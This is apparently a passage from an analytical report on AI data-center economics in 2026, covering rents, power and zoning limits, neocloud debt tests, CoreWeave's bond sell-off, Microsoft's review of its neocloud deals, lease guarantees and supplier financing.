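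Chip makers have the most to give up, since equipment costs equal half of the example provider's revenue. They may also feel a slowdown sooner than their customers do. Suppose a cloud company with ten sites like the example plans to add four in a year, which would require $14.4 billion of equipment. If weaker demand leads it to add only two, its equipment purchases fall by half, while its capacity still grows 20%. An analyst looking only at the cloud company's revenue would see slower growth and miss the drop in chip orders.

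Chip prices could fall too. A seller of durable equipment has to compete with the equipment it sold earlier, and *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies this old problem in economics to the AI industry. Old H200s that rent for less than Blackwell chips are an example. The paper predicts that value will move over time from chips and power toward the companies closer to the user. This long-run prediction is theoretical, and 2026 gives little evidence for it. NVIDIA has mostly supported its customers with rent guarantees and commitments to rent capacity, which expose it to their losses without lowering its prices.

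The argument that landlords would lose most is that they can't move a data center or easily use it for anything else, so if tenants need less space, the owner has to accept whatever the remaining tenants will pay. Long leases only delay this loss, and a landlord that is building without a tenant has no lease to delay it.

Providers that sell by the hour would lose revenue first, within weeks, and chip makers would lose orders within a few quarters. Landlords with signed leases would keep collecting rent for years unless their tenants failed. A 2027 forecast of large losses at landlords therefore needs a reason other than lower GPU prices.

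### When leasing grew and rents fell

Strong demand does not guarantee rising rents. From 2016 to 2021, the best recent test, landlords leased far more space but charged less for it.

The average asking rent for a block of 250 to 500 kilowatts in the main US markets fell 12% over those five years, from $136 per kilowatt per month to $120, before adjusting for inflation, according to CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2021* (2022). Tenants meanwhile took 493.4 MW in 2021, 31% more than the previous record, set in 2019, according to AZ Big Media's *Phoenix ranks No. 3 in U.S. for data center leasing activity*. The space available to rent more than doubled between 2016 and mid-2021, to 3.08 gigawatts (GW), according to CBRE's *Data center development flourishing*.

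Digital Realty's renewal spreads are a second measure, though they cover its buildings worldwide. The table compares its fourth-quarter spreads with the yearly changes in US asking rents from CBRE's *2022 U.S. Real Estate Market Outlook* (2021).

| Year | US asking rents | Digital Realty, cash renewal spread | Digital Realty, GAAP renewal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −4.4% | −2.6% | +3.2% |
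| 2019 | −1.9% | −0.6% | +4.2% |
| 2020 | −6.1% | +1.0% | +3.4% |
| 2021 | −0.4% | −3.9% | −2.6% |

The rent figures are consistent with each other. Starting from $136 and applying a 0.5% rise in 2017 and then the four changes in the table gives almost exactly $120. The renewal spreads don't follow the market closely. Digital Realty's cash spread was positive in the last quarter of 2020, the year asking rents fell most, and the company reported a 0.3% gain for all of 2018, so its renewal rents did not fall steadily over those years.

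The average combines very different results for small and large tenants. Digital Realty's *4Q21 Financial Results* (2022) shows that in the last quarter of 2021, tenants with up to 1 MW renewed $106 million of annual rent at a 0.7% increase in cash rent, while tenants with more than 1 MW renewed $42 million at a 14.0% cut. The company said it was working through "peak vintage renewals", meaning large leases it had signed when rents were higher. A large tenant could compare offers from several landlords, while a small one had less to gain from moving.

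After 15 years of 3% increases, the example landlord's tenant pays $272 million a year. A 14% cut at renewal would lower that to $234 million, still 30% more than the first year's rent. The landlord's income would fall from the year before, but its yield on the building's original cost would remain higher than at the start.

Rents fell because supply grew even faster than demand. When sellers are also willing to offer more at the old price, the formula becomes:

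price change = (demand shift − supply shift) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose that each year, at the old rent, tenants want 15% more space and landlords are willing to offer 22.5% more, and that the elasticities of demand and supply are 1 and 2. Rent then falls 2.5% a year while leased space grows 17.5%. Over five years, rent would fall 12% and leased space would more than double, which is roughly what happened. These shifts are invented to fit the record, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

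Cheap capital probably helped landlords build. Digital Realty (2020) borrowed €1.7 billion in early 2020 at an average interest rate of about 1%. By July 2026 it expected to pay between 4.5% and 5.5% on new long-term debt. On the example's $1.4 billion building, interest would be $14 million a year at 1% and $70 million at 5%, a difference of nearly a third of the rent. Euro interest rates were lower than dollar rates in 2020, so the comparison overstates the change for a US building. But a landlord borrowing at such low rates could accept a lower rent and still make a profit.

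Landlords also had much more unleased space than they do now. The table covers seven US markets for 2021 and eight for 2026. Months of demand are calculated from the space tenants took in 2021 and in the first half of 2026.

| Main US markets | 2021 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | 10.3% at mid-year | 1.4% |
| Vacant space, months of demand | about 8 | less than 1 |
| Growth in supply over a year | 17% | 33.7% |
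| Share of construction already leased | 44% at year-end | 80.4% |
| Unleased construction, months of demand | about 10 | about 6 |

Supply grew twice as fast in the year to mid-2026 as in 2021, yet asking rents rose. Supply growth is therefore a poor guide to rents unless we also know how much space landlords still have to lease.

Rents quickly went from falling to rising. Vacancy dropped from 10.3% in mid-2021 to 3.8% a year later, World Property Journal reported. Asking rents rose 5.9% in the first half of 2022, their first increase since 2017, according to CBRE, which had earlier forecast a 1.2% fall for the year. Digital Realty reported a cash renewal spread of 3.3% for the first quarter of 2022, one quarter after the 3.9% decline. In 2023, the average asking rent in North America rose 18%, the steepest increase on record, according to CBRE's *2024 Global Data Center Investor Intentions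 Survey* (2024).

Rents could fall again. If landlords finished all their unleased construction without finding tenants, vacancy would reach 9%, close to its level in mid-2021, when rents had been slipping for years. But landlords would first have to finish those buildings, which are difficult to supply with power.

### What restricts new supply

Power connections are the most important limit. US data centers used about the same amount of electricity throughout the 2010s because better efficiency offset the growth in computing, so landlords faced little competition for connections while rents were falling. In 2021, CBRE reported late substations in Northern Virginia, but the problem was local. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that waits for a grid connection now exceed five years in some regions. Buyers often wait several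 years for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and four to seven years for new gas turbines.

Companies can avoid some of these waits by generating electricity on site. Newkirk and colleagues compared the costs of a grid connection, gas turbines, and solar panels with batteries, including the value of the computing lost while the owner waits for power. Solar and batteries on a direct-current system, which avoids some conversion losses, were rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but they were faster to build. With the lost computing included, they were the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or 55% if gas equipment arrived sooner than expected.

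Doubling the example site's electricity bill would cost $60 million a year. If a more expensive power source let the site open three months earlier, the provider would earn another $75 million of gross profit, enough to pay for the first year's extra cost. Such power sources make supply more elastic over a few years, because a long grid queue no longer stops every project, but they do little for a tenant that needs a building next year.

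Local opposition is a newer limit. On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed development. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters were worried about energy bills and land use. The concern about bills has some basis, since a Virginia legislature report cited by Newkirk and colleagues found that grid upgrades for data centers could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

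The count overstates the direct effect on supply. Nine of the 40 results came from non-binding votes. Ohio communities passed 11 of the 17 full and partial bans, so a developer could often build in another town. But some of the new rules would affect a project like the example site. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 20 MW, a fifth of the example's server capacity.

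State governments could restrict far more capacity than towns can. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. At the state's 6.25% rate, tax on the example site's $3.6 billion of equipment would be $225 million, or about 3% of the provider's revenue when spread over six years. The company that buys the chips would pay the tax, and the landlord would be affected only if tenants chose other states.

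Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 GW of planned capacity in seven states could face cancellation or delays beyond 2030, with more than half of it in Texas. That is at least four times all the space in the eight markets CBRE tracks. But the estimate is a poor measure of lost supply because developers announce many more projects than they build. In mid-2025, JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) counted 31.6 GW of planned colocation space but only 7.8 GW under construction. Compute Forecast expects much lower risk for projects already under construction, so the votes should have little effect on the space that opens in 2027. They matter more for rents toward the end of the decade.

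### How scarcity reverses the pressure

When computing is scarce, a price cut by AI developers can raise the price they pay for it, so they earn less per token while paying more per GPU-hour. If lower token prices raised the whole industry's demand for GPU-hours by 12%, the formula with a demand elasticity of 1 would give an 11% rise in the price of a GPU-hour at a supply elasticity of 0.1, and a 4% rise at a supply elasticity of 2.

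Something similar happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it lowered some of its prices while paying extra for short-term computing. Anthropic bore the squeeze itself, and suppliers with capacity to sell earned more. This may not apply to a developer that had reserved enough capacity in advance.

Litowitz and colleagues argue that this pattern should be common, because each fall in the cost of AI makes new uses affordable. They compare it to the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap model in early 2025 was, in their account, followed by an explosion of demand. They don't measure how much of that growth the lower price caused. Their argument also holds only if customers spend more on AI when its price falls, and customers with fixed budgets would not.

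Rent's small share of costs also helps the landlord during a shortage. A 25% rent increase costs the example provider $45 million, which it could recover by raising its price 3.75%. If its customers paid $20 million per megawatt a year, close to IREN's recent price for three-year contracts, doubling the rent would add costs equal to only 9% of its revenue. A provider with customers waiting will usually pay the higher rent, because an empty site would cost it much more.

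Only companies with uncommitted capacity to sell can benefit from this, as Digital Realty did when some of its large leases expired. Contracts also differ too much for one rule to cover them all. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* reports that hardly any two data-center contracts are alike.

GPU prices and rents can also move in opposite directions. Chip shipments should grow quickly in 2027, and newer chips do more work per megawatt, so the hourly price of an older chip can fall while powered buildings remain scarce. Suppose the example provider signs a new lease at 25% more rent and then has to cut its GPU prices by 10%. Its gross profit falls from $300 million to $135 million, and its margin from 25% to 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the drop in profit comes from the lower GPU prices and the rest from the higher rent. The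 landlord's NOI rises from $160 million to $205 million in the same year.

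## How to test whether tenants can keep paying

A lease protects a landlord from falling GPU prices only while the tenant can pay. A neocloud uses its customers' payments to pay its landlord, lenders and power company, but its contracts with these parties end at different times. An analyst can test a tenant by comparing the end dates and then working out how much cash the tenant has left each year after paying its bills.

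### Five years of revenue, fifteen years of rent

Suppose the example provider has a five-year take-or-pay contract with a customer and a 15-year lease, with annual rent that starts at $180 million and rises 3% a year. The customer pays $6.0 billion over five years, and the provider pays $956 million of that in rent. When the contract ends, the provider still owes about $2.4 billion in rent over the next ten years, and no customer has agreed to cover it.

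| Contract | Length | Still owed after year 5, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's compute contract | 5 years | 0 |
| Provider's loan on the equipment | 5 years | 0 |
| Provider's lease | 15 years | 2,392 |

A lender can avoid most of this gap by making the provider repay the equipment loan while the customer is still paying, but the landlord can't, so it depends on the provider finding new business.

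In the sixth year the provider would owe $209 million in rent and about $120 million for power and other running costs. It could cover both by renting out its old chips at 75 cents per GPU-hour, 27% of the original price. A provider that has repaid its loan can therefore survive a very low price, as long as the chips still work and customers want to rent them.

If the tenant has to replace the chips, it needs new loans. If the new equipment costs the same and a five-year loan covers 80% of it, the tenant would need to charge about $2.44 per GPU-hour at 9% interest or $2.67 at 14%, close to the original $2.74. The landlord's rent in the later years of the lease therefore depends on the credit market as well as on demand for computing.

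Landlords can have a mismatch too, because an owner that borrows for five years against a longer lease usually has to refinance before the lease ends. In April 2026 the owner of a Nevada data center project tied to NVIDIA sold $4.59 billion of five-year notes, according to Treasury & Risk's *Data center-tied debt slides* (2026). If the example landlord had borrowed its full $1.4 billion for five years, it would need a new loan just as its tenant's customer contract ran out. Its NOI in the sixth year would be about $189 million, enough to pay interest at 9% ($126 million) but not at 14% ($196 million).

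A landlord can reduce this risk by repaying debt out of the rent. *CoreWeave Secures $850M Junk Bond, Nvidia Validation Drives 14% Stock Surge* describes an $850 million bond for a data center near Chicago. The borrower repays principal every six months. Despite the headline, the borrower is a subsidiary of the landlord, Prime Data Centers. CoreWeave is the tenant, with a 15-year lease worth about $2.2 billion, or $147 million a year. The bond doesn't add to CoreWeave's debt, but bondholders depend almost entirely on CoreWeave's rent.

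### A cash test for the example site

The example provider's gross profit is $300 million after $600 million of depreciation. Depreciation takes no cash, so the provider has $900 million a year before it pays its lenders. Suppose it borrowed 80% of the price of its equipment, or $2.88 billion, and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−5)

The provider runs out of cash when prices fall by:

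price cut = (cash before debt − yearly payment) ÷ revenue

| $ million a year | Loan at 9% | Loan at 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 300 | 300 |
| Cash before debt | 900 | 900 |
| Loan payment | 740 | 839 |
| Cash left | 160 | 61 |
| Price cut that uses up the cash | 13% | 5% |
| Gross profit after a 10% price cut | 180 | 180 |
| Cash left after a 10% price cut | 40 | −59 |

Gross profit is the same in both columns because interest is deducted after it. An analyst who looked only at gross margin would rate the two providers equally, although one of them couldn't survive a 10% price cut without new money. The extra five percentage points of interest cost $99 million a year, as much as an 8% price cut would.

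If one customer has reserved the whole site for five years at a fixed price, the provider's main risks are that the customer stops paying or that the site opens late. If the site opened three months late and the first loan payment were still due on the original date, the provider would have about $615 million of cash in the first year. That would leave it $125 million short of its loan payments at 9% interest and $224 million short at 14%. A provider that sells by the hour at $2.74 would need customers to pay for 86% of its hours at 9% interest, or 95% at 14%.

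The test overstates the provider's ability to pay because it leaves out head-office costs and tax and keeps rent at $180 million. By the fifth year, rent would be $203 million, and a provider paying 14% would have only $39 million left, or 3% of revenue.

It also shows how little of a backlog reaches the owners. In the 9% case, the provider keeps about $800 million of its $6.0 billion in contracted revenue after running costs and loan payments, slightly more than the $720 million it invested. At 14% it keeps about $300 million, so it would lose money unless it earned enough from the site after the contract to make up the difference.

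Lenders can also respond to risk by lending less. If they lent only 60% of the equipment's price, the payment at 14% interest would fall to $629 million and the provider could survive a 23% price cut. But the provider would have to put in $1.44 billion of its own money instead of $720 million. Tighter lending can therefore make the sites that get built financially safer, but it can also stop others from being built.

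### CoreWeave's autumn of 2026

A neocloud's borrowing terms can change quickly. In April 2026, for example, CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of notes due in October 2031 at 9.75% interest (CoreWeave, 2026). The notes are unsecured, so lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts if the company fails.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 14 | CoreWeave's shares fall more than 15%, and yields on its bonds pass 15% |
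| October 15 | The yield on the April notes passes 16% |
| October 16 | The shares end the week down 25% |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq 100 share index loses $2.5 trillion of market value in a day |
| November 9 | Banks tell Reuters they are reluctant to finance more AI deals |
| November 10 | CoreWeave raises its forecast, and its shares rise more than 5% in late trading |

By mid-October, Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured amount each year. Reuters translated that into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The conversion depends on how much of their money lenders would recover:

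chance of default in five years = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly cost ÷ (1 − share recovered))

Insurance costing 10% a year would imply a 57% chance of default if lenders recovered 40%, and a 71% chance if they recovered 60%. Sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk, so the actual chance was probably lower than either figure.

A fall in bond prices doesn't immediately raise the issuer's costs. At a 16% yield, the April notes would have traded at roughly 80 cents on the dollar, but CoreWeave still owed the same $171 million of interest a year. Its costs would rise when it next borrowed, since new notes of the same size at 16% would cost $280 million a year in interest.

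Dina reports that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave planned instead to take out a loan tied to a set of customer contracts, with an investment-grade rating and an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the rate on its junk bonds. Lenders evidently had more confidence in the customers' promises to pay than in CoreWeave as a whole. At a 7.25% interest rate, the example provider's loan payment would be $707 million and it could survive a price cut of 16%.

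CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. Its third-quarter interest expense of $846 million implies an average rate of about 7% a year, so most of its debt carried a much lower rate than the October yields suggested. Its operating income of $207 million covered only about a quarter of that interest. Depreciation lowers operating income without using cash, so the company can use that cash to pay the rest, but that leaves less for repaying loans and buying chips. It expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026.

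Customers now provide part of that money. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advances in the third quarter, when the company had a free cash flow gap of $7.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customers and hardware partners such as NVIDIA to supply most of the capital the company needs in 2027.

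A prepayment works like an interest-free loan from the customer. Suppose the example customer paid $1.2 billion, or 20% of its contract, in advance, and the provider credited $240 million against each year's bills. The provider could then borrow $1.68 billion instead of $2.88 billion. Its yearly cash after the loan payment would rise from $160 million to $228 million at 9% interest, and from $61 million to $171 million at 14%. But the provider would receive only $960 million a year in cash while reporting $1,200 million of revenue, so using reported revenue in the cash test would overstate the money available.

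CoreWeave's backlog rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, but this is weak evidence that customers ignored the sell-off. The quarter ended two weeks before the October fall, and CoreWeave had already announced more than $25 billion of the new commitments in August. The backlog also includes the company's own estimates, on top of the contracted revenue that accounting rules require it to disclose.

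CoreWeave's management argued in October that the backlog could cover the company's debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service. CoreWeave also has to pay running costs before it can repay lenders. At the example site, rent, power and other running costs take a quarter of revenue. At that rate, $104 billion of backlog would leave about $78 billion for lenders, chip purchases and owners. Today's debt also excludes the money CoreWeave still has to borrow to build the promised sites.

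### Weak demand or costly capital

Lenders became more cautious about the whole industry. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) found that some banks that had competed to finance AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from leading technology companies. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) reported that banks were cutting back data-center loans and asking for higher rates.

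Bond yields can rise and building can slow either because customers want less computing than neoclouds had planned for or because lenders want more interest for financing the same computing. An analyst has to look at other figures to tell which is happening.

| Figure | If demand is weak | If capital is costly | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of GPU-hours | Falls | Holds, or rises as building slows | Fell for newer chips after mid-October |
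| Data-center vacancy | Rises | Stays low | 1.4% in the first half |
| Gross profit at a full site | Falls | Unchanged | Not published |
| Interest per dollar of debt | Unchanged at first | Rises with each new loan | Higher for unsecured debt |

The companies blamed the market. Intrator wrote in an October 14 memo to staff that at times "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally" when a company is building a new type of business. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no clear trigger for that day's fall, but noted that a high inflation figure had briefly pushed the 10-year US government bond yield above 5.30%.

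The yield on CoreWeave's notes rose by more than six percentage points between April and October, while the government yield had risen by about 1.1 points since January. Most of the increase was therefore the extra return that investors wanted for the risk of lending to CoreWeave.

Skeptics focus on neoclouds' need to refinance. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates." Critics quoted by Reuters argued that a neocloud is also exposed to any fall in AI demand while its chips lose value and need replacing.

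クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) describes strong demand for GPUs alongside a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. A neocloud that loses its independence may still keep paying rent, because a buyer that wants its sites and contracts would normally take on the leases too, and might be a stronger tenant.

The October evidence favors costly capital as the explanation for the fall in CoreWeave's bonds. When they fell, spot rents for some NVIDIA chips were near their highest level and the company's adjusted operating margin was rising. The price falls in November give the skeptics some support, though SemiAnalysis blamed new supply more than weaker demand. A neocloud with unsold hours loses money whether the cause is new supply or weaker demand.

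The April fall in data-center bonds was closer to a scare about demand. A bond from the developer Edged Compute fell from 100 to 97.25 cents on the dollar in about a week, after a news story raised doubts about OpenAI. John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, told Treasury & Risk that OpenAI had raised more than $125 billion of venture capital and still supported long-term growth for cloud companies.

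Lloyd's argument also shows how costly capital can weaken demand. OpenAI's revenue covered only about half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter, so it relies partly on investors' money to pay its suppliers. If those investors became as cautious as CoreWeave's lenders, OpenAI would have less to spend on computing, even if its users wanted more.

Morgan Stanley strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with lower credit ratings might have to limit spending, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). A landlord with hyperscaler tenants could therefore see little change, while one with neocloud tenants could struggle to finance its next building.

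### Microsoft's review of its neocloud deals

Microsoft, an important customer of several neoclouds, was reconsidering its deals with them during the same weeks. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) relays a CNBC report of November 6 that Microsoft planned to concentrate on a few key suppliers while building more of its own infrastructure. The suppliers under review included CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale. *微软重估AI算力租赁策略，退出多项高风险数据中心项目* (财闻, 2026) puts the value of the outside computing deals under review at more than $80 billion.

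Microsoft canceled a UK data center project with Nscale in October, which put Nscale's plans for a stock-market listing at risk, according to Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). In November, Microsoft declined an option on more capacity in Texas that would have more than doubled the existing agreement and could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026).

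财闻 links the review to the limits on data centers that US voters approved on November 3. The vote can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft had already canceled the UK project and spent months switching off the capacity it rented from Oracle.

The review also does not show that Microsoft needs less computing. According to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in late October that construction delays at neoclouds had kept AI infrastructure spending below plan, and Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. A customer waiting for late buildings has a reason to prefer sites it controls. Oracle replied that demand for its AI infrastructure, including older chips, remained strong, according to Bloomberg.

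Microsoft still has to pay under its existing contracts, so the review doesn't change the next few years' revenue. But whatever Microsoft's reasons, the review makes renewal less likely, and a neocloud's landlord relies on renewal after year five. An analyst should assume that the neocloud will have to replace Microsoft when a contract ends, and test whether another customer could use the site.

### Who pays when a tenant fails

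Landlords can protect themselves against a tenant's failure in several ways, and each covers a different part of the loss.

| Protection | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or bank guarantee | Tenant, in advance, or its bank | Usually covers months of rent, not years |
| Parent guarantee | Tenant's parent company | The parent may fail too |
| Backstop | A stronger company, such as Google or NVIDIA | Often has a maximum amount and an end date |
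| Right to take over the lease | Tenant's own customer | The customer can choose not to use it |
| Residual-value guarantee | A tenant that leaves early | Covers the property's value, not the yearly rent |
| Re-letting | The next tenant | Pays only the market rent |

Backstops let a small neocloud lease a building that lenders would not otherwise finance. In August 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that also leases out data centers, announced that Google would back about $3.2 billion of the neocloud Fluidstack's obligations in New York State in return for the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

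A guarantee's end date matters as much as its amount. NVIDIA's guarantee of Nscale's rent in Ward County covers up to $860.3 million in the first five years, or 94% of the base rent due in that period. About $1.0 billion of base rent is due in the remaining five and a half years, when Nscale may also need new customers. Microsoft has the right to take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent, but it doesn't have to. For the example landlord, a guarantee of only the first five years' rent would cover $956 million of the $3,348 million due under the lease.

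Meta's guarantee on the Hyperion project covers the property's value when Meta leaves, not the rent Meta would have paid. If a tenant guaranteed that the example building would be worth $1.2 billion when the tenant left, and it was worth $900 million, the tenant would owe $300 million once, however long the building then stood empty. Such a promise is worth most when it comes from a company like Meta, which has large profits outside the project.

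If nobody else pays, the landlord has to find a new tenant. Suppose the example tenant fails at the end of year five. The landlord takes a year to find another, losing $209 million of rent, and the new tenant pays 20% less than the old lease for the remaining nine years. The landlord would lose about $645 million, or 27% of the $2.4 billion it was owed, before the cost of preparing the building. If market rents were 10% above the old lease, the higher rent would make up for the empty year.

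In late 2026 many landlords could expect to re-let at a profit, because rents have risen much faster than 3% a year since 2020. But neoclouds are most likely to fail together, when GPU prices are low and other tenants are also giving up space, so this test should use the rent from a weak market. A chip maker's guarantee has the same problem, since a slump in AI would reduce NVIDIA's sales while it was paying Nscale's rent.

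### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money behind these contracts comes from the companies that profit from them. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure, Fortune reported. NVIDIA also supports its customers with rent guarantees, and Google and Amazon support Anthropic by investing in it.

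There is a good case for such deals. A chip maker knows what its chips can earn and may find another user for them more easily than a bank. It can also afford losses that would ruin a neocloud. If a shortage of credit is stopping useful sites from opening, a supplier with cash can fund them and earn a return.

A supplier can gain from a sale even when the customer fails. Suppose one chip maker supplies all $3.6 billion of the example site's equipment, which costs it $1.44 billion to make, and invests $720 million in the provider to close the deal. If the provider fails and the investment becomes worthless, the chip maker still has $1.44 billion left from the sale, but the bank that lent the other $2.88 billion may not get its money back. The chip maker's willingness to invest is therefore weak evidence that the loan is safe.

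Supplier financing can also make demand look stronger than it is. If Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud, Google reports revenue that its own cash helped pay for. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue from customers in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay for much of its computing without such help. The concern is greater for a developer or neocloud whose costs far exceed its revenue.

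Customer prepayments are better evidence of demand than supplier investments, because the customer loses money if it doesn't need the computing. Prepayments are less convincing when the customer raised the cash from the same supplier. An analyst can estimate how much of a contract depends on users' spending by calculating the share of the buyer's costs that its own revenue covers, and treat the rest as dependent on investors.

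### A checklist for contracted revenue

The same questions apply to a landlord's leases and a neocloud's compute contracts. A weak answer is a reason to count less of the revenue or demand a higher return.

| Question | Stronger answer | Weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long must the customer pay? | Until after the last loan payment | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Is the site open? | Running, with the customer paying | Signed, but without finance or power |
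| What does the customer pay with? | Profits from its own business | Money from investors or from the seller |
| How much cash is left after rent, running costs and loan payments? | Enough to survive a 15% price cut on unsold hours | Nothing after a 5% cut |
| When does the debt fall due? | In stages, while the contract lasts | In one sum after the contract ends |
| What interest would a new loan cost? | Close to the rate on the old one | Far above it |
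| Who else has promised to pay, and until when? | A strong company, until the lease ends | A supplier, only for the first years |
| Who else could use the site? | Many tenants, at or above the current rent | Few tenants, at a lower rent |
| How much depends on one customer? | A small share | Most of the backlog |
| What does the total include? | Only payments the customer must make | Options, estimates and unbuilt capacity |
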